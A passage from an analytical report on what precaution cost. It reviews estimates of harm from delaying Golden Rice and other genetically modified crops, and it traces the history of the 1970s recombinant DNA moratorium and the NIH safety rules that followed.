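where 0.77 is the discount for receiving the benefits later. Waiting is the better choice only if the feared harm exceeds about $1.7 billion, which is equivalent to $199 million a year for ten years. With the high-uptake scenario, the annual figure is $1.36 billion.

The $199 million is therefore the smallest loss the government could have feared for its delay to make sense. It doesn't measure what India lost or how dangerous the rice is. Wesseler and Zilberman call it an indicator of the economic power of the opposition. That interpretation works only if India had a finished rice to approve. If the rice was not ready, that alone would explain why nobody was growing it.

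Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the health loss separately. They calculated that a launch in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) over all future years and a launch in 2012 would have saved 4.14 million, a difference of about 1.4 million. DALYs count blindness and illness as well as early death, and these totals give less weight to later years. The difference is the loss from delaying all future benefits by ten years, although Wesseler and Zilberman describe it as life-years lost "over the past decade". The loss by 2012 would have been smaller, because farmers would have taken years to switch to the new seed.

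Critics objected that no Golden Rice was available in 2002 and that other remedies for the deficiency existed. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that they chose 2002 because experienced rice breeders had expected the crop by then, and they blame regulation for the missed date. They agree that affordable alternatives would make Golden Rice unnecessary, but point out that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and that the alternatives are likely to be expensive. This is a reasonable answer for India, where supplements still miss many children. The choice of 2002 is harder to defend, because the only version that existed then was the prototype with 1.6 micrograms per gram.

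### Olvera's estimate of 106,000 deaths

In June 2026, Abi Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, published the most detailed recent forecast, *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera 2026). She estimated that the campaign against the rice had led to the deaths of about 106,000 children in 11 countries between 2006 and 2024. She published the full calculation, so anyone can change the assumptions and recalculate the estimate.

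For each country and year, she multiplies the number of deaths among children under five by a series of fractions. For India in 2021 the calculation is

665,000 × 0.219 × 0.58 × 0.33 × 0.372 × 0.75 ≈ 7,800 deaths.

- **0.219** is the share of the deaths due to the deficiency. Olvera assumes that 37% of Indian children were deficient and that deficiency makes a child 1.75 times as likely to die.
- **0.58** is the share of those deaths that vitamin A supplements don't already prevent.
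- **0.33** is the reach of the rice by 2021 if India had launched it in 2009. It allows for gradual adoption, a ceiling of 70%, and the many deficient children who live outside the rice-growing states.
- **0.372** is the effect of the rice on a child who eats it. The rice would supply only 19% of the daily need for vitamin A, but Olvera assumes that the first doses do the most good.
- **0.75** is a discount for conflicting evidence. Pooled trials of vitamin A supplements show a fall in child deaths of either 12% or 24%, depending on the statistical method, and she takes the midpoint.

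India accounts for 79,000 of the 106,000 deaths. Olvera's range of 71,000 to 141,000 for the total reflects only the disagreement about the supplement trials, and several other assumptions affect the estimate at least as much.

For example, Olvera assumes that 65% of the beta-carotene survives three to six months of storage. The study she cites found only about 13% left after ten weeks. With that figure, her total falls to about 40,000. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which led the breeding in the Philippines, is working on lines that lose less beta-carotene. Olvera also assumes, without direct measurement, that meeting 19% of the daily need brings 37% of the benefit. If the benefit were proportional to the dose, her total would fall by about half.

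Her figures for the number of deficient children are probably too high as well. They imply that 40% of young Indian children were deficient in 2017, but a national survey from 2016 to 2018 found 17.5%. The survey used newer methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but using the lower one would halve her estimate of Indian deaths in those years. For the Philippines, her model estimates that about 31% of children were deficient in 2008, but the national survey that year found 15.2%.

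Her starting point is also too broad, because it includes all deaths under the age of five. A large share of these are newborns, who eat no rice, and the trials behind her estimate gave supplements to children aged six months or more. A few choices in the calculation are conservative, such as using the beta-carotene levels of farmers' varieties instead of the much higher laboratory levels, but the calculation as a whole is not, although Reason describes it that way.

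Olvera also estimates that the delay blinded between 210,000 and 425,000 children. She multiplied her estimate of deaths by two and by four, based on WHO figures, so any error in that estimate also affects this one. Blindness accounts for more than half of her estimate of 7 to 12 million lost years of healthy life. She probably counted some of these years twice, since about half the children who go blind from vitamin A deficiency die within a year.

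### How many children does the deficiency kill?

Olvera's critics object that the deficiency now kills far fewer children than it used to. They cite a figure of about 17,000 deaths worldwide in 2021, which comes from *Global, regional, and national burden of vitamin A deficiency (1990–2021)* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That study uses data from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates the causes of death in every country, and finds that deaths fell from 188,000 in 1990 to 17,374 in 2021. Olvera's inputs imply about 145,000 deaths in 2021 in her 11 countries alone, after allowing for supplements but before her discount for the conflicting trials.

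Her totals for child deaths are recent UN figures, which fall steeply over time, so it isn't quite right that she used old death rates. But her estimate of how much vitamin A deficiency raises a child's risk of dying relies on studies published between 1983 and 1993.

The lower figure is very uncertain too, with a 95% uncertainty interval of −57,000 to 76,000 deaths. The deficiency might therefore kill no children, or four times as many as the central estimate. The project also counts only deaths from diarrhoea and measles, while the supplement trials measured deaths from every cause.

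The project's estimate has also changed for reasons unrelated to children's health. *Basis for changes in the disease burden estimates related to vitamin A* (Hess, McLain and colleagues, 2021) compares two editions of the project's results. For 2017, the earlier edition estimated 233,000 deaths and the later one 24,000. The project had changed its methods and concluded that the deficiency was much less dangerous than it had thought. For instance, its estimate of how much the deficiency multiplies a child's risk of diarrhoea fell from 2.35 to 1.14. It also stopped counting lung infections because their link to the deficiency was no longer statistically significant. Hess and colleagues warn that the change may not reflect a real difference in the burden of disease.

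So Olvera's implied death toll would have looked plausible under the older method but looks much too high under the newer one. The table below recalculates her total using both methods. It also shows the effect of later launch dates, since she assumes that countries could have started between 2006 and 2013. For the last column, I scaled her results for every year by the same proportion, chosen to match 17,374 deaths in 2021.

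| Launch of Golden Rice | Deaths by 2024, Olvera's death rate | Deaths by 2024, lower death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2006 and 2013, depending on the country | 106,000 | 13,000 to 17,000 |
| 2012 in every country | about 60,000 | 7,000 to 9,500 |
| 2017 in every country | about 14,000 | about 2,000 |

The last column assumes that all the world's deaths from the deficiency occur in Olvera's 11 countries, which favors her forecast. The ranges come from two ways of handling her discount for the conflicting trials.

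A later launch lowers the total so much because adoption starts slowly. If the rice had launched in 2017, most farmers would still not have switched to it by 2024. The yearly loss would have reached about 3,800 deaths in 2024 at Olvera's death rate, and it would keep growing for some time if the rice stayed off the market.

### When the rice was ready

Estimates of the harm from delay depend as much on the assumed launch date as on the death rate. Choosing that date requires judging when farmers could have had the rice if nobody had opposed it. The table shows the state of the crop alongside the actions of regulators, protesters and courts.

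| Year | State of the rice | Regulation and opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Prototype with very little beta-carotene | The project begins planning for GM rules |
| 2001 | Seeds reach IRRI in a type of rice grown commercially in the United States | |
| 2005 | Second version, with far more beta-carotene | |
| 2008 | IRRI tests nine different gene insertions in confined trials | |
| 2011–2013 | IRRI tests the most promising insertion in the field | Protesters destroy one test plot in 2013 |
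| 2016 | Best lines still yield less than ordinary rice | The Philippine Supreme Court has temporarily suspended trials of GM crops |
| 2017 | Lines with a different insertion grow adequately | Developers apply for approval in Bangladesh |
| 2019 | | The Philippines declares the rice safe to eat |
| 2021 | | The Philippines allows farmers to plant it |
| 2024 | | A Philippine court revokes the permit |

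Wesseler and Zilberman's date of 2002 looks far too early. The prototype would have given an Indian child only about 5% of the vitamin A needed each day, on Olvera's assumptions about diet and storage. Her own dates are also optimistic. She puts the Philippine launch of Golden Rice in 2006, a year after the second version appeared, but breeders still had to cross that version into local varieties and test the results over several seasons.

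The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover argue that breeding was the main obstacle. Genetic engineers can't fully control where new genes land in a plant's DNA, so each successful insertion has to be tested separately. Their *Disembedding grain* (2016) reports that after more than 14 years of work at IRRI, the best varieties still yielded less than the same rice without the new genes. Few farmers would choose such a crop. Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* reports that as of 2016 nobody had submitted the rice to the Philippine regulator. In the same article, Stone says the destruction of one small plot is unlikely to have made much difference.

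Indian breeders had similar trouble. Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines*, crossed an early insertion into Swarna, a very widely grown Indian variety. The plants were dwarfed, with pale leaves and drastically lower yields. The inserted genes had landed inside one of the plant's own genes, which is involved in handling a growth hormone, and disrupted it. This matters for Olvera's total because three quarters of it depends on India having a usable crop in 2009.

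### Did regulation slow the breeding?

Defenders of the rice reply that the breeding itself would have gone faster under lighter rules. Regulators approve each insertion separately, and each one needs its own expensive safety tests. Breeders therefore have a strong incentive to choose one insertion early and cross it into every variety, instead of developing several at once. Wesseler and Zilberman argue in their 2016 reply that working in parallel would have improved the chances of success, but that regulation made it too expensive.

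Adrian Dubock of the Golden Rice Humanitarian Board, which oversees the project, says that GM rules shaped and impeded the research at every step from the board's first meeting in August 2000. He says the rules also made it harder for research institutes to share seed, and that most international organisations quietly avoided funding GM crops. His account appears in *Activists played 'no role' in delaying Golden Rice*, a response to Stone published by the Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site that supports GM crops. According to the response, Greenpeace, which led the campaign against the rice, helped create the international agreement behind many of these rules. Dubock has inside knowledge of the project, but he also has a reason to blame outsiders for its problems.

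His complaint about funding has some independent support. HarvestPlus, a large programme that breeds more nutritious crops, uses only conventional breeding for the crops it has released or will release soon. *Improving nutrition through biofortification*, a review of the programme's evidence, explains that conventional breeding avoids the regulatory hurdles and is widely accepted. Regulation can therefore affect which crops scientists work on at all, and this effect would never show up as a delayed application. The programme's conventionally bred crops presumably prevented some of the deficiency, so we would have to subtract that benefit from the harm from neglecting GM crops.

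Neither side has shown how many years regulation added. Regulation didn't cause the new genes to disrupt the plant's own genes, and IRRI was testing nine insertions in 2008, so the rules had not forced it to rely on a single one from the start. But lighter rules might have let it breed three or four of them into farmers' varieties and then drop the bad one without losing years of work. Even the Genetic Literacy Project concedes that nobody can prove exactly what effect the activists had.

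The 2012 row of the table applies if lighter rules would have saved five years, and the 2017 row if regulation caused only the delay after the rice was ready. Even the 2017 row assumes that every country could have launched the rice as soon as the Philippine trials succeeded. The estimate of 106,000 deaths assumes an even earlier launch, which I don't think the breeding record supports.

### Would the children have eaten it?

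Olvera also assumes in all her figures that farmers would have planted the rice and that deficient children would have eaten and absorbed it. She bases her ceiling of 70% adoption partly on IR8, a rice variety that spread through the Philippines after 1966. Farmers adopted IR8 for its bigger harvests, but Golden Rice gives them at best the same harvest, so they would need another reason to switch, such as a higher price or a subsidy.

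In The Conversation, Stone and Glover report that farmers in a major rice-growing area of the Philippines had already stopped growing the varieties into which the new genes had been bred. They add that families poor enough to suffer from vitamin A deficiency often have no land. The Philippine regions with the most deficiency included part of Manila, where nobody grows rice, and a mountain province where farmers are unlikely to plant lowland varieties. Families like these would have to buy Golden Rice from shops, and they might not be able to pay extra for it.

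Consumers' attitudes could matter as well. Researchers at Mapúa University in the Philippines found that people's acceptance of the rice was associated with how it was explained to them and how easy they thought it would be to buy, according to *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops.

It is also uncertain how much vitamin A malnourished children would get from the rice. In a study of healthy adults, the body made one microgram of vitamin A from every 3.8 micrograms of beta-carotene in the rice, which is much better than the WHO's general figure of 12 for plant foods. A 2012 study of children found an even better rate, but the journal retracted it because the researchers had not told the participants that the rice was genetically modified. The journal did not dispute the measurements.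 A bigger problem is that the children in the study ate balanced meals containing fat, which helps the body absorb beta-carotene. Deficient children often eat little fat and have gut parasites, which also interfere with absorption.

The rice could still have worked. People deficient in vitamin A may convert beta-carotene into it more efficiently than well-nourished people do, and a government could have bought the rice for school meals. A limited launch would have answered many of these questions, but the rice's opponents helped prevent one.

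### Permits and court rulings since 2021

The case for blaming precaution is much stronger for the delay after 2017. By then the rice grew adequately. Food-safety regulators approved it in Australia and New Zealand in 2017, in Canada and the United States in 2018, and in the Philippines in 2019, which is good evidence that fears about eating it were exaggerated. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers plant it.

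In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit after Greenpeace and a group of farmers and scientists petitioned against the rice. The court cited the precautionary principle and ordered all cultivation to stop. Its ruling also halted a GM eggplant. There is little doubt that precaution caused this restriction. The case then went to the Supreme Court, where it was still pending when Olvera published her estimate in June 2026. No country was growing the rice commercially then.

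The ruling's direct harm is probably small, because the Philippines has already greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. Olvera estimates that Golden Rice would prevent about 130 deaths a year in the country even if it were the only rice grown there. The ruling could do more harm by discouraging larger countries from approving the rice.

Bangladesh has had an application since 2017 and has still not decided. *Development and Field Evaluation of Near-Isogenic Lines of GR2-EBRRI dhan29 Golden Rice* (Biswas, Swamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that breeders there have put the new genes into a variety that covers about a quarter of the country's irrigated rice area in the dry season. Farmers already know this variety, so they would be easier to persuade to grow the Golden Rice version. Olvera estimates that Golden Rice would prevent about 270 deaths a year in Bangladesh and 10,400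 in India, again if all domestic rice were Golden Rice. The future harm from delay therefore depends mostly on India, where heavy domestic opposition had kept the rice from being considered at all, according to Wesseler and Zilberman in 2016.

Another GM rice, rich in iron and zinc, won approval in April 2026. In earlier field trials, a rice of this type contained enough of both minerals to supply 30% of the average requirement for each. The approval suggests that regulators will accept GM rice bred for nutrition, but Golden Rice also had its regulator's approval when the court stopped it. The two crops are easy to confuse. The summary of ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) describes a successful harvest of Golden Rice, despite the headline, so the article is not reliable evidence that Philippine farmers have started planting Golden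 Rice again.

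## Other modified crops: places that planted and places that waited

Farmers have grown other GM crops commercially since 1996, so researchers can measure how well the plants do in ordinary fields. Where one region planted a crop and a similar region banned it, they can also use the first region's results to estimate what the second one lost.

Most of these crops have one of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate (sold as Roundup), so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant or "Bt" crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Many science academies and regulators have reviewed the crops on the market and judged them safe to eat.

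### Average gains

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), the usual source for what farmers gain, pooled 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, GM varieties raised yields by 22% and profits by 68%, and reduced pesticide use by 37%, but the effects differed greatly between the two traits.

| Average change | Insect-resistant crops | Herbicide-tolerant crops |
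|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −42% | +2% (not significant) |
| Cost of pesticide | −43% | −25% |
| Farmers' profit | +69% | +64% (not significant) |

Yield gains were also 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where pests do more damage. So a poor country that rejects an insect-resistant crop probably loses much more per hectare than a rich country that rejects a herbicide-tolerant one.

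Farmers' skill doesn't seem to explain the yield gains. Early adopters are often better farmers, so a simple comparison with their neighbours overstates the seed's effect, but studies that adjusted for other inputs and conditions found slightly larger yield effects. Industry funding made no significant difference to the yield results. Journal articles reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other publications did. Klümper and Qaim suspect that reports by campaign groups understate the benefits, but journals may also prefer striking results.

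In 2016 the US National Academies found no sign that American yields had grown faster since farmers adopted GM crops, so the 22% average is a poor guide to what a rich country would gain. Farmers may still have saved money and labour.

### Canola in Australia

Australia's national regulator approved herbicide-tolerant GM canola, an oilseed, in 2003. The main canola-growing states then imposed moratoria, which New South Wales and Victoria kept until 2008 and Western Australia until about 2010. Canadian farmers had been growing the crop since the mid-1990s.

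The states' official concern was trade, since the national regulator had already dealt with safety. They feared that foreign buyers would reject Australian grain or pay less for it. The fear was reasonable. The European Union halted trade in American rice in 2006 after finding traces of an unapproved GM variety, and Japan suspended imports of American wheat in 2013 for a similar reason, according to *From convention to innovation*.

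Biden (2016), in *Comparing the Adoption of Genetically Modified Canola in Canada and Australia*, estimated what the moratoria cost between 2004 and 2014. This master's thesis was the basis for a 2018 journal article by Biden, Stuart Smyth and David Hudson. Biden turned Canada's adoption record into an S-shaped curve that levelled off at 80% of canola land, then applied it to the area that Australian farmers actually planted:

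loss = extra GM hectares × (margin per GM hectare − margin per ordinary hectare).

Surveys of Australian farmers gave two very different values for the difference in margins.

| How Biden measured margins | GM canola compared with ordinary canola | Effect of the moratoria |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from yields, costs and one fixed price | A$106 more per hectare | Loss of A$486 million |
| Reported by the farmers | A$41 less per hectare | Gain of A$189 million |

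Biden prefers the first result, partly because a few bad harvests distort the second. In one year, a single farmer who harvested almost nothing had 70% of the GM hectares in the Western Australian margin data. Biden also argues that farmers would not adopt a crop that lost them money. This is less persuasive, because most Australian farmers did not adopt GM canola. When GM growers compared margins directly in the surveys, 37% said GM canola did better, 32% saw no difference and 31% said it did worse.

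The estimated loss of A$486 million is probably too high. It assumes that GM and non-GM canola sell for the same price, but Anderson (2019), in *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, found that non-GM canola sold for about A$32 a tonne more in Western Australia between 2011 and 2018. Including that premium lowers the loss to roughly A$300 million. Anderson also found that GM varieties had reached no more than about 20% of canola land in the states that allowed them. If GM canola's share of that land is capped at 20% instead of 80%, the loss falls below A$75 million over the eleven years. That figure may be too low, because breeders developed good non-GM hybrids partly in response to the moratoria, and GM canola might have spread further without that competition.

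South Australia kept its moratorium longest. In a review, Anderson estimated that it cost the state's canola farmers up to A$33 million from 2004 to 2018, or about A$10 a year for each hectare of canola. The state got little in return, since its grain sold for no more than grain from states that grew GM crops, and it sent about the same share of its canola to Europe as they did. The government lifted the moratorium in 2020 on the basis of Anderson's review, according to *Genetic Modification for Agriculture*.

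The environmental harm from waiting was also modest. Biden estimates that Australian canola farmers would have used 12% less weedkiller with GM canola. It would also have prevented 24,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over the whole period, about as much carbon dioxide as Germany's reactor closures added every six hours.

### Eggplant in Bangladesh and India

Poor farmers had more to gain from Bt eggplant. About 150,000 of them grow eggplant in Bangladesh, where a caterpillar called the fruit and shoot borer destroys 30% to 60% of the crop even when farmers spray often. Growers typically spray more than 80 times in a season of four or five months, according to *Impact of Bt Brinjal Cultivation in the Market Value Chain* (brinjal is the local name for eggplant).

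India's biotechnology regulator cleared a Bt eggplant in 2009, but the environment minister blocked it indefinitely in February 2010. Bangladesh released its own Bt varieties with the same inserted gene in 2014, so its experience is good evidence of what Indian farmers missed.

The strongest result comes from a randomised trial by Ahmed and colleagues, which found 51% higher yields, according to *Impact of genetically modified Brinjal (Bt brinjal) on farmers’ income and production*. Farmers received the Bt seed at random, so greater skill among adopters can't explain the difference. *Transgenic and genome-edited fruits* cites other research that found a yield gain of about 20% and extra income of $616 to $704 per hectare.

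A much larger figure comes from an unpublished survey by scientists at the Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute, described in *Bt Eggplant Project in Bangladesh*. Bt growers earned $2,151 per hectare and other growers $357. The institute released the crop and supplies seed, so it has an interest in the crop's success, and the scientists did not assign seed at random. Not everyone benefited. When Haque and Saha (2020) interviewed 101 growers for *Biosafety Measures, Socio-Economic Impacts and Challenges of Bt-brinjal Cultivation in Bangladesh*, 75% reported higher yields and 72% higher incomes.

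The number of growers rose from 20 to 20,695 in four years, but they planted only about 6% of the country's eggplant land. If Indian farmers had planted the same share of their roughly 700,000 hectares of eggplant and gained the same income per hectare, they would have earned an extra $25 million to $29 million a year. Planting all of that land could have brought in over $400 million a year, though the extra supply would have lowered prices and passed much of the gain to consumers.

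### Resistance and other disappointments

These estimates assume that the gains last, but insects and weeds can evolve resistance. Indian farmers adopted Bt cotton quickly after 2002, and at first their incomes rose and they used much less pesticide. Keshav Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone found in *Long-term impacts of Bt cotton in India* (2020) that the pink bollworm then became resistant, other pests multiplied, and by 2018 farmers were spending more on insecticide per hectare than before Bt cotton. In Bangladesh, however, the eggplant borer has so far remained vulnerable to the Bt protein.

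In the American South, many farmers have gone back to older herbicides and hand weeding because some weeds now survive glyphosate. Some Australian growers avoid planting GM canola in every rotation because they worry about the same problem. Multiplying the gains from a crop's first few seasons by the number of years of delay can therefore overstate the loss.

A crop can also fail for commercial reasons. Burkina Faso adopted Bt cotton in 2008 but suspended it in 2016 because of concerns about fibre length.

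### Kenya's ban

An unfounded fear clearly caused the restriction in Kenya. The cabinet banned imports of GM food in 2012 after a French study by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues claimed that GM maize caused cancer in rats. The journal retracted the study. The legal scholar Khamala notes that a government task force finished its report in 2014 but that the government kept it secret. Officials treated the import ban as a ban on cultivation too. President William Ruto lifted it in 2022, and lawsuits then held up new crops until a court dismissed the main case in November 2024.

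*Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya* (Kovak, Ochugboju and colleagues, 2024) estimates that five years of delay may have cost farmers and consumers $157 million. This includes $67 million for Bt maize, $1.2 million for Bt cotton and $89 million for a potato that resists the disease late blight. But scientists were still developing the potato in 2024, so its share, more than half of the total, is a forecast of what a delay would cost over the following decades.

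The maize estimate assumes that farmers could have had the crop in 2019, but the varieties didn't finish their national trials until 2021. The ban may have slowed those trials, but Kovak and colleagues don't separate its effect from ordinary delays in breeding and testing. Kenya released Bt cotton in 2020, while the ban was in force, but farmers still lack a cheap and reliable supply of seed.

Several of the organisations behind the estimate have a stake in the crops. The African Agricultural Technology Foundation leads the maize project, and the International Potato Center is helping to develop the potato. In *Price of fear* (2024), the Alliance for Science, which campaigns for GM crops, describes the estimate's aim as finding "the cost of this fear". Another partner, ISAAA, has joined the seed company Bayer and the industry group CropLife in holding workshops on GM crops for Philippine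 judges, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). This is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### Forecasts of deaths in Africa

In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017) assume that Kenya could have had Bt maize in 2006, 13 years earlier than Kovak and colleagues assume. On that basis, they estimate that earlier adoption could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives. They put the cost of a ten-year delay at $184 million or $419 million, depending on how much they expect extra food to reduce stunting, the failure of malnourished children to grow normally.

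Their best-known result concerns a Nigerian cowpea that resists a caterpillar called the pod borer. They estimate that each year of delay would cost the country $33 million to $46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. Wageningen University's announcement said a year's delay would "theoretically" take that many lives, an important qualifier because nobody had counted any deaths.

Wesseler and colleagues estimate how many calories a larger harvest would add, and then how many fewer children would be malnourished. In their calculation, each Nigerian eats 4.5 kilograms more cowpeas a year, an increase of a quarter, although the new variety raises yields by only an eighth. They don't explain the difference in the main text, and using the smaller increase would roughly halve the effect on stunting. But they may have missed some of the benefit, because they count the cowpeas' calories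 and not their protein. Nigeria approved the crop in 2019, two years after they had expected farmers to have it.

They also suggest why fear can delay a crop so effectively. Here, as in the Golden Rice model, a government can have reason to wait even if the loss it fears is only about two thirds as large as the benefit it would give up. Opponents can therefore succeed by raising doubts shortly before a decision, even if they can't show that the crop is dangerous.

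### The size of the losses

The table converts the main estimates into yearly losses. I calculated the loss per inhabitant from rounded populations.

| Crop and place | Estimated loss per year | Loss per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|
| Canola in Australia, Biden's higher estimate | A$44 million | A$2 |
| Canola in South Australia, Anderson | A$2.2 million | A$1.30 |
| Maize in Kenya, Kovak and colleagues | $13 million | $0.25 |
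| Cowpeas in Nigeria, Wesseler and colleagues | $33–46 million | $0.20 |
| Rice in China, *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China* | $12 billion | $9 |

Most of these losses are moderate, although they matter more to the farmers who bear them than the averages suggest. Chinese rice is the exception. China issued safety certificates for Bt rice in 2009 but never let farmers grow it commercially, largely because of public distrust. The estimate of $12 billion a year looks high. It implies an average loss of $400 per hectare across China's roughly 30 million hectares of rice, whereas GM canola earns farmers an extra $46 to $64 per hectare, according to *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*. A quarter of that estimate would still be a large loss, because so many people grow and eat rice.

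The European Union's reluctance to grow GM crops may also have added to climate change. In 2022, Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated that growing them widely in the EU would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, almost as much as the German reactor closures added. At the $50 a tonne used for the German estimate, that cut would be worth about $1.7 billion a year, or less than $4 per European. Most of the benefit is indirect, because if Europe harvested more from the same land, farmers elsewhere would need to clear less forest. The estimate therefore depends on European farmers achieving the expected yields and on the spared land staying uncultivated.

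The large death tolls come only from forecasts, because the comparisons of real farms measured harvests, incomes and pesticide use, not deaths. Those comparisons could have missed serious harm to health. Wesseler and colleagues, for instance, left out illness caused by pesticides, which may be substantial among people who spray their eggplants 80 times a season.

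## The recombinant DNA moratorium in the documentary record

Nobody has statistically estimated what caution about recombinant DNA cost. Scientists everywhere observed the 1974 pause, so there is no comparison group of laboratories that carried on as before, whereas some countries planted GM crops while others waited. The evidence consists of letters, official rules, memoirs and histories, and several of the writers were defending their own decisions.

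### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In early 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the virus's genes as they multiplied, making them easier to study. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, objected strongly. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, he feared that the altered bacteria could spread a cancer gene through the population.

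Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. In June 1972 Mertz joined SV40 to bacterial DNA by a new, much simpler method. She then destroyed the molecules in a steriliser instead of putting them into bacteria (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used the simpler method to make bacteria copy recombinant DNA, and scientists began phoning Berg to ask for the materials. Some were planning what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found that they hadn't thought about the dangers at all, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

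In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), one kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The letter also advised care with other animal DNA, but the rest of the field could continue. This was the first time scientists in any discipline had agreed to halt experiments in a new field, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

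In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and voted to replace the pause with safety rules. The table shows how long each stage lasted.

| Period | Restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 1971 to July 1974 | Berg's laboratory alone puts no tumour-virus DNA into bacteria | About 2½ years |
| July 1974 to February 1975 | Worldwide voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment | 7 months |
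| February 1975 to June 1976 | Interim rules based on the Asilomar agreement | 16 months |
| June 1976 to December 1978 | First official US guidelines | 30 months |
| January 1979 to about 1982 | Looser guidelines, with further cuts in 1980 and after | About 3 years |

The moratorium was therefore short and covered only part of the field. Most of the possible loss comes from the safety rules, which restricted many more experiments for much longer.

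### How the safeguards worked

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment was meant to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Its four levels ranged from P1, little more than careful ordinary practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive if they escaped. One such strain, *E. coli* χ1776, needs nutrients it can't get in the human gut.

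The guidelines required more protection for experiments that seemed more dangerous. At Asilomar, the organisers had ranked inserting frog genes into a bacterium near the bottom of the scale of risk and inserting cancer-causing genes into a human virus at the top. The guidelines also banned a few experiments outright, including some that would spread antibiotic resistance.

A laboratory that broke the rules risked losing its NIH money. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) reports that companies were free to ignore the rules but followed them more rigorously than most universities did. Katja Grace wrote this case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know what the episode could teach people preparing for the risks of AI. The study also reports that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists had believed, so the safeguards gave less protection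 than they seemed to.

The 1976 guidelines also lacked a clear revision process, so a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. By the start of 1979, even Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, was complaining that the rules were loosening too slowly.

### Delays to virus research

The restrictions most affected researchers who wanted to clone the DNA of animal viruses, or copy it in bacteria. The virologist David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, set aside his plans to study polio this way. Under the 1976 guidelines, much of this work needed a P4 laboratory, and the United States had hardly any ready.

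Some of the work went ahead in Europe instead. In France, Lennart Philipson and Pierre Tiollais got permission to clone fragments of an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, in a P3 laboratory. American scientists would have needed a P4 laboratory for the same experiment. At an NIH hearing in December 1977, a British scientist pointed out that Europeans were already doing studies that the American rules still prevented.

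American work on tumour viruses picked up after the rules changed. In September 1979, for example, Hager, Chang and colleagues reported using an approved weakened host to clone a virus that causes cancer in mice (*Molecular cloning of the Harvey sarcoma virus closed circular DNA intermediates*). Mertz had made her SV40 molecules seven years earlier, which gives a rough upper limit on the delay to this kind of experiment. About two of those years came before the 1974 letter, when only Berg's group was holding back.

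Cancer research as a whole lost much less than that, because scientists could study the same viruses in other ways. Mertz kept studying SV40, and her fellow student John Morrow found an enzyme that cut the virus's DNA at a single point, which gave researchers a fixed mark for mapping its genes. Nobody has identified a cancer treatment that the rules delayed, although such a delay would be hard to trace through so many intermediate discoveries.

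### The race to make insulin

Insulin is a better test of whether the rules delayed a medicine, because several groups were competing to make it in bacteria and Yi describes how the rules affected each of them.

In early 1977, Axel Ullrich at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using the carrier pBR322, which the NIH had approved but not yet certified. His group discovered the mistake in February, kept working with the clones for several weeks and then destroyed them. It later published a paper that reported cloning the gene with a different, certified carrier. The reported experiment was finished only three weeks after that carrier was certified, so some people suspected that the group had not repeated the work. Either way, the rules seem to have delayed the group by months at most.

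Walter Gilbert's Harvard team went to a P4 laboratory in Britain and cloned only rat genes there. Cloning the natural human gene required P4 conditions, and Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in April 1976, did not want to work under them. Genentech instead paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. The NIH rules were aimed at unknown fragments of natural DNA, so they did not prevent this.

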